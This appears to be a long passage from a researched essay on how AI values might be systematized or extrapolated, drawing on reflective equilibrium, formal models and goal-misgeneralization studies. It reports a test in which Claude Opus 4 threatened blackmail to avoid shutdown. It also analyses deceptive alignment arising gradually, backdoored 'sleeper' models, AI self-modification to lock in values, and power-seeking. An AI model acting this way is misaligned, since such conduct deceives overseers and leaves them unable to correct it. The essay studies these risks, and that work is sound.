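Moral concern for gods and ancestors declined mostly because one religion displaced another or people stopped believing, not because people applied a principle like Bentham's. This narrowing therefore gives Ngo's account little support, even though a thorough systematizer should drop whatever the principle leaves out. Concern for the dead has also often outlasted religious belief. Courts enforce the wills of the dead, and people who expect no afterlife are still upset when someone vandalizes a grave.

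Some of what looks like a widening of moral concern is the return of an older concern. The Māori of the Whanganui River already regarded it as an ancestor when New Zealand recognized it as a legal person, a step that might otherwise seem the furthest extension of modern moral concern.

### How far the record favours either account

The record favours Armstrong's account for most people, but less strongly than the step-by-step history of the law suggests, because bargaining and court procedure would have made the law change in steps anyway. The ratings are better evidence because people with nothing at stake still rank family above strangers and favour punishing villains and protecting forests.

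Ngo's account fits a small number of people very well. Lay, Bentham and Singer each applied one idea beyond the limits their neighbours accepted, and Bentham gave up something the idea didn't cover. Such people have had influence far beyond their numbers, as Wise's career shows. A society could therefore get its arguments from systematizers while most of its members go on extending concepts.

The octopus case fits neither account neatly. People who condemn torturing an octopus seem to respond to suffering itself, but most of them haven't reduced their other values to that. They appear to have added a general concern about suffering to their existing loyalties and reverences. This isn't systematization by the earlier test of how many terminal values a person ends up with, because none of the old values has become a special case of the new one. It isn't quite extrapolation either, since the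 new concern applies to creatures unlike any in the old circle of concern. It might be a stage in the mutual adjustment of cases and principles, or the point where most people stop.

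## Wide reflective equilibrium: revising principles and cases together

Many moral philosophers think that when a principle conflicts with a verdict about a case, either may have to change. They keep revising whichever seems less secure until the principles and verdicts fit. John Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. Goodman thought we should give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change.

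Philosophers recommend the method rather than predict that agents will follow it, much as Armstrong does with concept extrapolation. Some of them have now specified it precisely enough for a computer to follow, so we can see where an agent that used it would end up.

### Judgments, principles and background theories

In a 1951 paper, Rawls described the moral verdicts he thought worth starting from, which he called considered judgments. A person reaches a considered judgment calmly, knowing the facts, with no stake in the answer, and without consciously applying a moral principle. Without the last condition, a utilitarian could derive her verdicts about lying from utilitarianism and then count them as evidence for it.

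According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls thought people have considered judgments at every level of generality, so the nurse may be as sure that honesty matters as she is that she should tell this patient her dose. The entry distinguishes judgments from principles by their role. Judgments are the views she actually holds, and principles are an attempt to represent those views.

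The next step is to propose principles and see where they clash with the judgments. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It may seem plausible that whatever the majority wants is just, but we are sure that people have a right to freedom of conscience, and surer of this than of the principle. Rawls therefore concluded that basic liberties come before the will of the majority.

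In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. Someone seeking narrow equilibrium adjusts only her moral judgments and principles. Someone seeking wide equilibrium also considers background theories, such as theories of what persons are or how societies work, and may revise those too. Daniels wanted these theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgments they help to test, since otherwise people could invent a theory to protect whatever they already thought.

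### An evening with one visit to make

The nurse has one free evening. She can visit a friend who is recovering from an operation and has plenty of other visitors, or sit with an old man on her ward who has none. She is confident that she should visit her friend. She also accepts the principle that her spare time should go to whoever most needs company, which fits nearly all of her other judgments.

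In narrow reflective equilibrium, she has only her confidence to go by. She amends the principle to put friends first if she is surer of her judgment about her friend, and sits with the old man if she is surer of the principle. Her views fit together either way, but she hasn't asked whether her confidence is justified.

In the wide version, she also considers where the judgment came from. Hanson's theory that people visit the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies would give her a reason to distrust the judgment. It would also explain why she stopped visiting two friends once they were unconscious. The case for Hanson's theory doesn't depend on her views about whom to visit, so it meets Daniels's condition. But Benson-Tilsen's account of friendship suggests that habits such as visiting are part of what a friendship is, so she might soon have no friends if she always went where the need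 was greatest.

She could reasonably conclude that friends come first, including friends who will never know she was there. She would then have amended her principle and given up her old judgment that there was no point in visiting someone unconscious. A nurse who found Hanson more convincing and Benson-Tilsen less so might spend the evening with the old man. So the wide version gives her more to think about but doesn't guarantee an answer.

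### Between the two accounts

When the nurse looks for a principle that covers her judgments, she is doing what Ngo describes. She is closer to Armstrong when she keeps a firm verdict and works out what "friend" or "visit" had meant in it. Baumberger and Brun describe reflective equilibrium as a stable position between a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person started with and a "progressive" pull from her goals as an inquirer. This closely resembles Ngo's balance between conservatism and simplicity, although an inquirer's goals can include more than simplicity.

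The method still differs from each account in one important way. Someone seeking equilibrium may overturn any of her old verdicts, whereas an extrapolator overturns almost none. Rawls's principles only have to represent a person's outlook correctly, so she need not come to want what they describe for its own sake, as a systematizer does. The nurse could reach equilibrium with a neat principle for trading off her four values and still care about all four. The principle would then be the kind of summary that Ruthenis thought an agent would use without coming to value it.

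### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. They begin with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, together with the negation of each one and the logical links between them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which act as her principles. The score of a theory T and commitments C, for an agent who started with commitments C₀, is

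Z = 0.35 × A(C, T) + 0.55 × S(T) + 0.10 × F(C, C₀).

A, or *account*, measures how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. S, or *systematicity*, is high when a few principles have many consequences. F, or *faithfulness*, measures how much of her starting position she has kept. Beisbart and colleagues chose the weights for their examples and checked that somewhat different weights gave the same results in those examples.

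Each of the three measures equals 1 − x², where x is a kind of shortfall:

- For account, x is a number of penalty points divided by the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply costs 1 point. A consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted costs 0.3.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
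- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. New commitments cost nothing.

The agent keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the best score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the best score. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

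### The nurse's seven sentences

One of their examples has seven sentences with no content, only links. The nurse can supply some. Two of her sentences are possible principles: "Always answer patients' questions truthfully" and "Always do what most comforts the patient." The other five are about cases:

| Sentence | Does truthfulness imply it? | Does comfort imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a patient her dose if she asks | Yes | No view |
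| Tell a dying woman who asks that her dog has died | Yes | Implies the opposite |
| Tell a man who asks that his scan is clear, when it is | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a man who asks that his scan is clear, when it isn't | Implies the opposite | Yes |
| Sit with a patient who is too frightened to sleep | No view | Yes |

The nurse starts out accepting all of these except the lie about the scan, which she rejects. She has no view yet about the two principles. With the weights above, the procedure goes as follows:

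| Step | Her principles | Her commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truthfulness; sit with frightened patients | The five she started with | 0.986 |
| 2 | The same two | She adds truthfulness and rejects the comfort principle | 0.989 |
| 3 | Truthfulness | No change | 0.993 |
| 4 | Truthfulness | She drops sitting with frightened patients | 0.998 |

At the end, everything she accepts follows from one principle about telling the truth. She no longer has a view about sitting with frightened patients because none followed from that principle, though she hasn't found any argument against doing it.

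She has three ways to deal with this commitment. She loses 0.10/49 of a point for faithfulness if she drops it, 0.35/49 for account if she keeps it without a principle behind it, and 0.55/49 for systematicity if she makes it a second principle (49 is seven squared). She therefore drops it, because faithfulness has the smallest weight. If the weights were 0.35 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.45 for faithfulness, she would end with two principles and go on sitting with her patients.

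Beisbart and colleagues find their results highly plausible, and they are when the commitments are just letters. It's harder to see the nurse's result as progress. Beisbart and colleagues point out that their model treats all commitments as equally firm and that one could add a weight for each. The nurse would presumably give a high weight to comforting frightened people. But the result would then depend heavily on the weights, which she would have to get from outside the model.

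The procedure usually reaches the highest score available to the agent. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments on the seven sentences, and the agent reached that score in 95% of them. In 75% of those, her commitments also exactly matched the consequences of her principles, a state they call full reflective equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

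### Different starting points, different equilibria

Critics have long objected that two people could follow the method perfectly and still disagree. Rawls declined to guess whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested convergence with the same formal model, using weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. He generated 13,000 random sets of links among seven sentences and ran the procedure from two random starting points on each.

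About half of the 26,000 runs reached full equilibrium. In 77% of these, the starting point allowed only one full equilibrium. In the rest, the agent could have reached others, because the program broke tied scores at random. Freivogel also looked at the 2,444 pairs of agents in which each starting point led to a single full equilibrium. The two agents reached the same one in only 27% of these pairs.

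Agents did move closer together, however. Only 7% of the pairs that reached full equilibrium started with compatible commitments, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction, but 31% ended with them. Freivogel also ran every possible starting point for 30 sets of links. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different outcomes. Still, in all 30 sets, every sentence that one outcome included had its negation in another, so an agent could justify either answer to any single question, depending on where she started.

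*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) reaches a more pessimistic result with a different model. Its agents consider one case at a time, each a list of features that are present or absent. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a new case conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, move the central case or change the limit.

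This is a lot like the nurse extending "a beggar I meet" to the woman on the phone. Once an agent has accepted or rejected a case, she never changes her mind about it. In groups of ten agents who began with different principles, nearly every agent ended with a different one. Agents who began with the same principle and the same intuitions could still diverge, because they could respond differently to each conflict. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged.

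The two models probably differ so much because Freivogel's agents prefer simple theories and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's do not. Freivogel's agents ended with compatible views more often when systematicity had a high weight than when it had a low one. If this carries over to real agents, it is easier to predict from an agent's starting values where it will end up if it looks for simple principles than if it extends its concepts case by case. The simple principle it reaches may still be a bad one.

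Defenders of the method reply that it can be useful even if it leads to several equilibria. Brophy mentions the suggestion that people can compare equilibria by how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence, as scientists do with rival theories. Freivogel adds that people who discover that others have reached different equilibria have a reason to reconsider their own. Neither his agents nor Baumgaertner and Lassiter's can do this, because they never meet. Both papers suggest studying agents that interact, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that such agents would agree much sooner.

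### Tidying up prejudice

The philosophers Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that the method gives moral intuitions credibility without justifying it. Someone who starts with prejudices may end up with the same prejudices, only better organized. Peter Singer has made a similar objection since the 1970s. It matters to him partly because of his view about animals. Most people's considered judgments favour eating meat, so a method that starts from those judgments gives meat-eating an advantage that Singer thinks it doesn't deserve.

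The usual reply is that the method filters judgments before using them and then tests them against background theories. Strictly applied, Rawls's filter would exclude any judgment in which a person has a stake, so no husband in Kant's neighbourhood could have relied on his judgment that husbands were superior to their wives. But the husbands would have applied the filter themselves, and they probably didn't think they had a stake.

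Background theories are better protection because other people can check them. But prejudice could easily survive in a theory of what persons are, one of Daniels's examples. Someone who thought women irrational might have accepted a theory that included this view, and believed that it had independent support. Evidence about how people behave would help more. The simulations can't test this part of the method because Beisbart and colleagues model only the narrow version. They suggest building background theories into the logical links between sentences, but then the agent couldn't revise them.

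Beisbart and colleagues think it is premature to call the method too conservative, because in their model that depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative procedures, one of which only tidies up the agent's starting views. The model changed the agent's views more than tidying did under some weights and less under others. It mostly did better when account and systematicity had high weights.

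This only partly answers Brandt and Hare, who wanted people to lose their prejudices, not just to move away from where they started. The nurse did move away when she gave up sitting with frightened patients, but what she gave up was a kindness. An agent who prefers simple principles could easily keep a prejudice that fits one and lose a kindness that doesn't.

### Whether the agent ends with few principles or many

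Rawls's description of the method doesn't fix how many principles an agent should end up with. He ended with two principles of justice and gave one of them priority, but he was considering only the main institutions of a society. The formal model has a built-in preference for few principles, and part of it is rather crude, because any theory with exactly one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, even if hardly anything follows from it. If faithfulness had no weight, an agent could get a perfect score by accepting any single principle and its consequences, whatever she had believed before. Her starting commitments would still influence where she ended up, though, because an agent following the procedure picks her first theory to suit them.

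The seven-sentence example exaggerates the pull towards a single principle, however. Suppose the nurse has about a thousand commitments. One principle implies 900 of them, and the other hundred fall into five groups of twenty, each with its own principle. With the original weights, the penalty for dropping the hundred would be 0.10 × (100/1000)² = 0.001. The penalty for adopting five more principles would be only about 0.55 × (5/1000)² = 0.000014, so she should end with six. Every extra word carried the same penalty in the example of the nurse's twenty judgments, but here the penalty for an extra principle is much smaller when the agent's views cover more ground.

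The agent is most likely to drop commitments that don't belong to any group. If the nurse has one more commitment, to stay late with the old man who taught her to read, and it has nothing to do with the other thousand, the penalty for dropping it is tiny. The penalty for adding a seventh principle to cover it is about sixty times as large. So an agent with these weights would keep several broad concerns and lose its one-off attachments, unless it gave them extra weight. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that the results depend crucially on the weights and on the number of sentences. They decline to draw a general conclusion about how well any version performs.

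An agent might also never apply the method to all of its values at once. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that the method works only for a narrow range of applications, and so can't be counted on to drive change across all of philosophy. If the same is true of a person's values, the nurse might reach one equilibrium about what to tell patients and another about money, with no principle connecting them.

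### Constitutions for AI systems

Brophy compares wide reflective equilibrium with the training of large language models, focusing on Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In this technique, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers in light of them. An AI judge then compares answers using the same principles, and training pushes the model towards the ones the judge prefers.

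Brophy compares the text that a model first learns from to a person's unfiltered intuitions, because it contains most of what people think, including their prejudices. Answers that human reviewers have chosen or ranked are like considered judgments, the model's trained behaviour is like principles, and the constitution is like a background theory. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour are looking for counterexamples. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy takes this as evidence that the model's conduct under pressure didn't cohere with the values its developers had tried to teach it.

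The comparison fits some parts of training better than others. Brophy lists the constitution among both the moral principles and the background theories. But a background theory should have independent support, and he acknowledges that for the model a constitution is a set of instructions. He also grants that language models don't hold beliefs or endorse principles as people do, and that developers want safe behaviour more than justified moral views. On his account, it is the designers who reflect, and they adjust the model.

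Brophy's main criticism is that training uses the constitution to correct the model's answers but doesn't use firm judgments about cases to correct the constitution. He recommends that developers treat its principles as revisable and involve many more kinds of people in writing them. The criticism applies more clearly to the training than to the developers, who can rewrite a constitution between models. Anthropic published a new one for Claude in 2026, after Brophy's paper.

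Brophy also suggests prompting a model to revisit its own values from time to time, in light of new cases and changing principles. The model would then seek equilibrium itself instead of relying on its designers to adjust it. It might correct a principle in its constitution that leads to a cruel result, which a model with fixed principles couldn't do. But it could also drop a commitment its developers cared about because nothing else it accepted supported that commitment. Developers who want to allow such revision could measure faithfulness as the formal model does, against the agent's initial commitments and not its most recent ones, so that a long series of small changes still counts as a large one.

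## From systematized values to a simple maximizing goal

Ngo worries in *Value systematization* that an AI with a tolerable mixture of values might systematize them into something dangerous. He doesn't set out the worst case as a formal argument, but its steps might go like this:

1. Capable agents that reflect on their values feel pressure to systematize them.
2. This pressure is stronger than their conservatism.
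3. The simplest values they can state in the terms of their world-model are broad.
4. An agent with a broad value pursues it without limit.
5. The resulting value is far from the values its training gave it.

If all five steps hold, the AI ends up with a simple maximizing goal that nobody intended. The chance of all five is about 17% if each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, though nobody has a good way to estimate the individual probabilities. A low total wouldn't mean an AI is safe, because one with forty values could still be dangerous if it pursued just one of them without limit.

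### Do smarter agents have simpler values?

Ngo and Ruthenis disagree about whether most agents want simplicity strongly enough to rebuild their values for it. Ngo has since given a reason why the pressure to simplify might grow with ability. An agent that tries hard to achieve its goals looks for unusual options, and its concepts often won't cover them. An AI that wants to comfort a widower might think of imitating his wife's voice, and then it has to decide whether that would be a lie. A less inventive AI would never face the question. If the inventive one settles every such case arbitrarily, its concept of lying becomes a long list of special cases.

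Some of Ngo's readers replied that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a single-celled paramecium, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. One reader also distinguished a goal from its description. Suppose an AI has to pick a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal more briefly, but it will accept the same numbers as before.

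Ngo answered with the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning the truth, that person would have to imagine a world with different physics and faked photographs from space. It would be much simpler to want to go into space or to the poles, and several old goals might become the same new goal.

This works well for concepts that an agent drops as its world-model improves, but few of an AI assistant's early values depend on such concepts. The assistant will probably keep its concepts of honesty and kindness however much it learns, because it needs them to predict what people will do.

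### Earlier versions would object

Yudkowsky's best-known example of an extreme outcome is an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles, which are worthless to anyone else. Ngo doubts that systematization would go this far. The AI would start with goals closely related to its training tasks, and a universe of squiggles would seem alien and undesirable to it at that stage. If it were about as conservative as people, it would hesitate to let its values change so much. Ngo expects early AGIs to be, if anything, more conservative than people, because large networks need simplicity less than brains do.

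The early version's objections may not protect its values, because it may never get to judge the final result. Suppose the AI accepts any revision that keeps 95% of its current verdicts, and each revision overturns a random twentieth of them. After twenty revisions, only about 36% of the original verdicts will never have been overturned. The original version would have rejected the final one, but it only had to approve the first revision. A far-sighted AI could avoid this by comparing every revision with its original values, as long as it keeps a record of them and still cares what they were. It may stop caring, much as most adults choose a career without considering what they wanted at age ten.

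A large network may also protect an AI's old values less than Ngo suggests. He compares a mind that systematizes to a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory. The ranger still remembers what she knows about the animals, because it's useful to have the facts ready, but the theory now organizes them. A large network could likewise have the capacity to remember everything it learned about honesty and still come to want honesty only as a means to something else.

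### Simple at which level of detail?

Ngo also doubts that squiggles would be much simpler than larger-scale goals. Even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would think about the world at many levels of detail, so it would have concepts for friendships and governments as well as for molecules. With those concepts, "maximize power" or "maximize intelligence" could be about as brief as any microscopic goal, and "maximize human flourishing" might not be much longer. These goals are also closer to what the AI valued at first, so a conservative agent would prefer them.

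Yudkowsky has a different reason for expecting tiny things. Many goals amount to maximizing the number of objects of some kind, and the most efficient way to do that is to make each object as small as it can be while still counting. An AI that wanted as many satisfied customers as possible would have a high-level goal, but it might still fill the universe with the smallest things that met its definition of a satisfied customer. So Ngo may be right about what the AI would want, but we could still know little about what it would build.

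It's also unclear whether the simplest values are broad. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that they may be, because a goal with fewer restrictions can be easier to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions in English". They note that OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. People broaden their goals in a similar way. We grow up wanting approval from the people around us, and some of us later seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations.

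In the French example, a model drops a restriction on language, which is very different from acquiring ambitions for the world. A value can also be both short and narrow. "Finish the task in front of me" is about as short as anything on Ngo's list, and an AI assistant constantly uses the concept of its current task. An AI that merged obedience, reliability and thoroughness into this value would have systematized its values to quite a large degree, but it would have little reason to seek power unless someone gave it a task that required a lot of power.

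### Wanting power for its own sake

The commenter who found it odd that an AI would want power for its own sake preferred the usual account, in which AIs want it as a means. That account relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things, such as resources and staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. Ngo thinks the same things can also become final goals, which he calls convergent final goals. If acquiring resources helps with nearly every training task, training will reward it almost every time, and the AI may learn to want resources for their own sake. Curiosity and success are human examples, since they help with almost anything and many people more or less want them for themselves.

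Ngo had distinguished these possibilities in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he describes AIs as "influence-seeking" if they want power either as a means or as an end. *What goals will AIs have?* also treats goals of this kind as a special case of proxies, which are goals that correlated with reward during training but can diverge from it later. They are one of the paper's hypotheses about the goals of a fictional AI called Agent-3. The others include the goals Agent-3's developers wrote down, a distorted version of those goals, and the reward itself.

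The people who design a reward can also confuse means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what someone ultimately wants with what they believe will help bring it about. A hospital that wants its patients to recover might reward an AI for ordering tests, because thorough doctors order them. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example in which even slightly mixing the two leads to very poor results, judged by what the person really wanted.

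An AI that wants power only to achieve a limited goal can give that power back when it finishes, unlike an AI that wants power for its own sake. If the first AI's goal is unlimited, the two will be hard to tell apart, because both will always have a use for more power.

In Ngo's central story, an AI systematizes towards convergent final goals. He accepts that it might also systematize other goals, but finds those harder to reason about. That difficulty seems a better reason to study power-seeking than to expect it.

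### Where "as much as possible" comes from

Even a very broad value needn't be something to maximize. "Never lie" is simple and applies everywhere, but an agent can follow it perfectly by keeping quiet. "Treat everyone equally" requires an agent to compare how it treats different people, without giving it a quantity to increase. A nurse who systematized her values into "leave no patient worse off than I found him" would have a simple principle for all her work and could fully satisfy it on each shift.

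Training might remove a limit that a goal ought to have. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. There were more boxes than keys during training, so another key was always worth having. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which it could not use. An AI that is always short of money or computing power in training might similarly learn to want more of them without learning when to stop.

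A limited goal can also lead to unlimited effort, because the agent can always try to become more certain of achieving it. Suppose an AI wants only that one patient survives the night, and each monitor it installs halves the chance of missing an emergency. Each monitor helps less than the last but still helps a little, so the AI never has a reason to stop. If it also cares slightly about not wasting equipment, and counts using a monitor as a thousandth as bad as the patient's death, it will install nine. If it cares a thousand times less about waste, it will install nineteen.

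Even a weak second value can do a lot to restrain an agent, but an agent that had systematized all its values into one would lack this restraint. Limiting its goal would therefore protect people less than limiting the goal of an agent that still had many values.

How much power an AI with an unlimited goal would seek also depends on its circumstances. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power if they were rational about means. It argues that the claim has some truth but probably doesn't predict much in general, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, the key to the drug cabinet gives more power to a nurse who wants to treat pain than to one who wants to keep patients company. The prediction is more useful for agents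 with a good chance of getting almost complete power, since that would serve nearly any goal.

### Far from what, exactly?

The claim that the final value would be far from what training gave the AI is easy to confuse with the claim that it would be far from what the developers wanted. An AI that merges a trained taste for stockpiling resources with its curiosity into a desire for power has stayed fairly close to its trained values, but the result is still bad. An AI that moves from obedience to benevolence towards all agents has moved some distance from its trained values, but its developers might accept the result.

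Ngo and colleagues expect training to produce some unwanted goals even if the AI never reflects. For example, when supervisors judge answers by their own false beliefs, an AI can score higher by being convincing than by being truthful. An AI might also come to care about the scoring process itself.

They don't think keeping a good value alongside a bad one would necessarily help. They imagine an AI that values both honesty and making as much money as possible, and is very good at finding ways to make money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of the best plans it finds will probably be honest by its standards but not by ours. The AI still has both values, so it hasn't systematized them, but its unlimited desire for money constantly pushes it toward such plans.

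### How good behaviour becomes a means

Ngo and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for an AI that earns high reward mainly because doing so serves some other goal. Ngo's account of systematization suggests that deceptive alignment could develop by degrees, though researchers tend to discuss it as if a model either is deceptive or isn't.

Suppose an assistant tells reviewers the truth for its own sake and also likes having access to new tools. It notices that reviewers who trust it give it more access. Over time, it comes to value influence over people, and it sees honesty and access to tools as parts of that influence. It still tells the truth, perhaps in the same words, and would act differently only if a lie would increase its influence and nobody could find out.

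Next, suppose it learns enough about its own situation to understand how training works. According to Ngo and colleagues, a high score would then help it in two ways. Its supervisors would be more likely to trust it and use it widely, and training would be less likely to change its goals, including the new value, because training reinforces whatever led to the high score.

They illustrate this with two agents that have the same unwanted goal. One cares only about immediate results, so it acts on the goal during training, scores badly, and training changes it until it behaves well. The other plans far ahead, so it behaves well throughout training and still has its goal at the end. If this is right, training tends to remove narrow unwanted values and keep broad ones. This would be a reason to expect broad values in AI systems even if those values weren't especially simple.

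There is some evidence that a hidden pattern of this kind can survive. Ngo and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to behave well in training and badly once the date in their input showed that training was over. The bad behaviour often persisted through safety training in the largest models. But the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would develop it by systematizing its values.

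If an AI systematizes its values only after its release, Ngo would rather describe it as mostly aligned at first than as secretly deceptive. This is harder for testers to deal with in one respect, because a tool for detecting hidden motives would find nothing in an AI that doesn't have any yet. Value concretization might push a deceptive AI back towards good values, though probably not strongly.

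### Changing oneself directly

Many things limit how fast people's values can change. Their habits outlast their opinions, they feel guilty when they act on a new principle that hurts someone, and their friends notice and object. For example, someone who becomes a utilitarian will probably still visit his mother a few days later.

One of Ngo's commenters pointed out that an AI that could modify itself might lack most of these. Another expected the same problem in people once technology for altering brains becomes good enough. He added that a model might change far more, and less predictably, from some additional training than an adult does from reading for a comparable time. It could also change less, depending on how large the developers make the updates.

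A reader asked whether an AI would need an extremely detailed understanding of its own network to steer its values. Ngo thought it would to change them in general, but not in limited cases. If he decided to think about strawberries all day, every day, his values would probably end up somewhat more related to strawberries, and he could predict this without any neuroscience. An AI whose developers train it on its own reasoning might similarly influence its values by returning to a subject often enough.

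However, an AI could use the same ability to keep its values from changing. For example, an honest AI could lock in its honesty before it had finished thinking about ethics. Ngo and colleagues list preserving existing goals among the things that would help with almost any final goal. Ngo has also suggested that AIs might give up some intelligence to avoid large changes in what they want.

A lot would depend on when an AI became able to modify itself to preserve its values. If it still had its early mixture of values, it would preserve the mixture, including any bad values in it. If it had already replaced the mixture with a desire for influence, it would preserve that desire, and the old values could not return. So self-modification strengthens the argument for a simple maximizing goal mainly if systematization produces such a goal before the AI can modify itself.

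### Strange goals instead of simple ones

Yudkowsky and Soares are the most prominent people to warn of an AI with worthless goals. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect an AI to end up with a mixture of strange goals, but that outcome doesn't depend on the five steps.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to care primarily about small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky guessed about one chance in four and said he had never considered the question before. He said the squiggles could just as well be giant mechanical clocks. His argument depended on the result having no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view.

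Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Training might give an AI preferences much faster than evolution and learning gave them to us, and a good share of these might survive its reflection, although he thought their survival much less likely. Alternatively, random details in the first version of the AI's way of reflecting might become permanent. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that reflection simplifies values. It requires an AI with strong preferences, however many, that a world of thriving people doesn't satisfy best.

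In one critique of the book listed by 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects to reasoning from what most possible goals are like. He says that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this doesn't tell us much about where he will hit. Ngo's five-step argument avoids this objection because it describes a process that leads from particular early values to particular later ones. But it relies on claims about simplicity, conservatism and breadth, any of which could be false.

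Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On his view, an AI that would reach a terrible goal after enough reflection is dangerous only if it reaches that goal before an actual chance to seize power, and then acts on it. Ngo's comparison with a politician who works out what he wants only after winning the election suggests one way this could happen. The chance to seize power would itself be a new situation and might set off the reflection.

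## Whether extending old concepts prevents the same drift

An agent that keeps its values and only extends the concepts in them can still end up with crude values without any systematizing, even though it replaces nothing and so seems to avoid the five-step path to a simple maximizing goal. Its old verdicts don't settle new cases, and it may settle each one by the simplest feature that fitted the old cases. Suppose the nurse learned to be truthful mostly by reading patients what was on their charts. She might extend truthfulness to "read out whatever the chart says", and keep doing so after a colleague has falsified a chart. She would still value what she calls honesty for its own sake, and she would have overturned none of her old verdicts.

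### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

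The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level. In such cases, Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often. An agent can move right at almost every step but reaches the coin only once per level.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Developers who know which two features to separate can therefore use a small change in training as a remedy. A maze experiment was less encouraging. The agents had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the agents still headed for the corner rather than the cheese.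 They stopped only when the region was quite large.

The simplest feature can be hard to identify in advance. In another maze, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, but few people would have said beforehand that colour was simpler than shape.

None of these agents reflected on its values, so the experiments don't show how a careful extrapolator would behave. But they do show that it might start from a value its designers didn't intend. If training has given an agent the value "go right", extending that value faithfully will still take it past the coin.

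Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case closer to a simple maximizing goal. Their agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, it always did better by chopping faster, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". When it became skilful, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it wiped them out permanently. The agent's growing skill created the new situation, and there it pursued the goal that set no limit on chopping.

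### Holding two goals open

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem by having the agent consider more than one goal. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, and with two agents that used their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

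| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Hedges between two inferred rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

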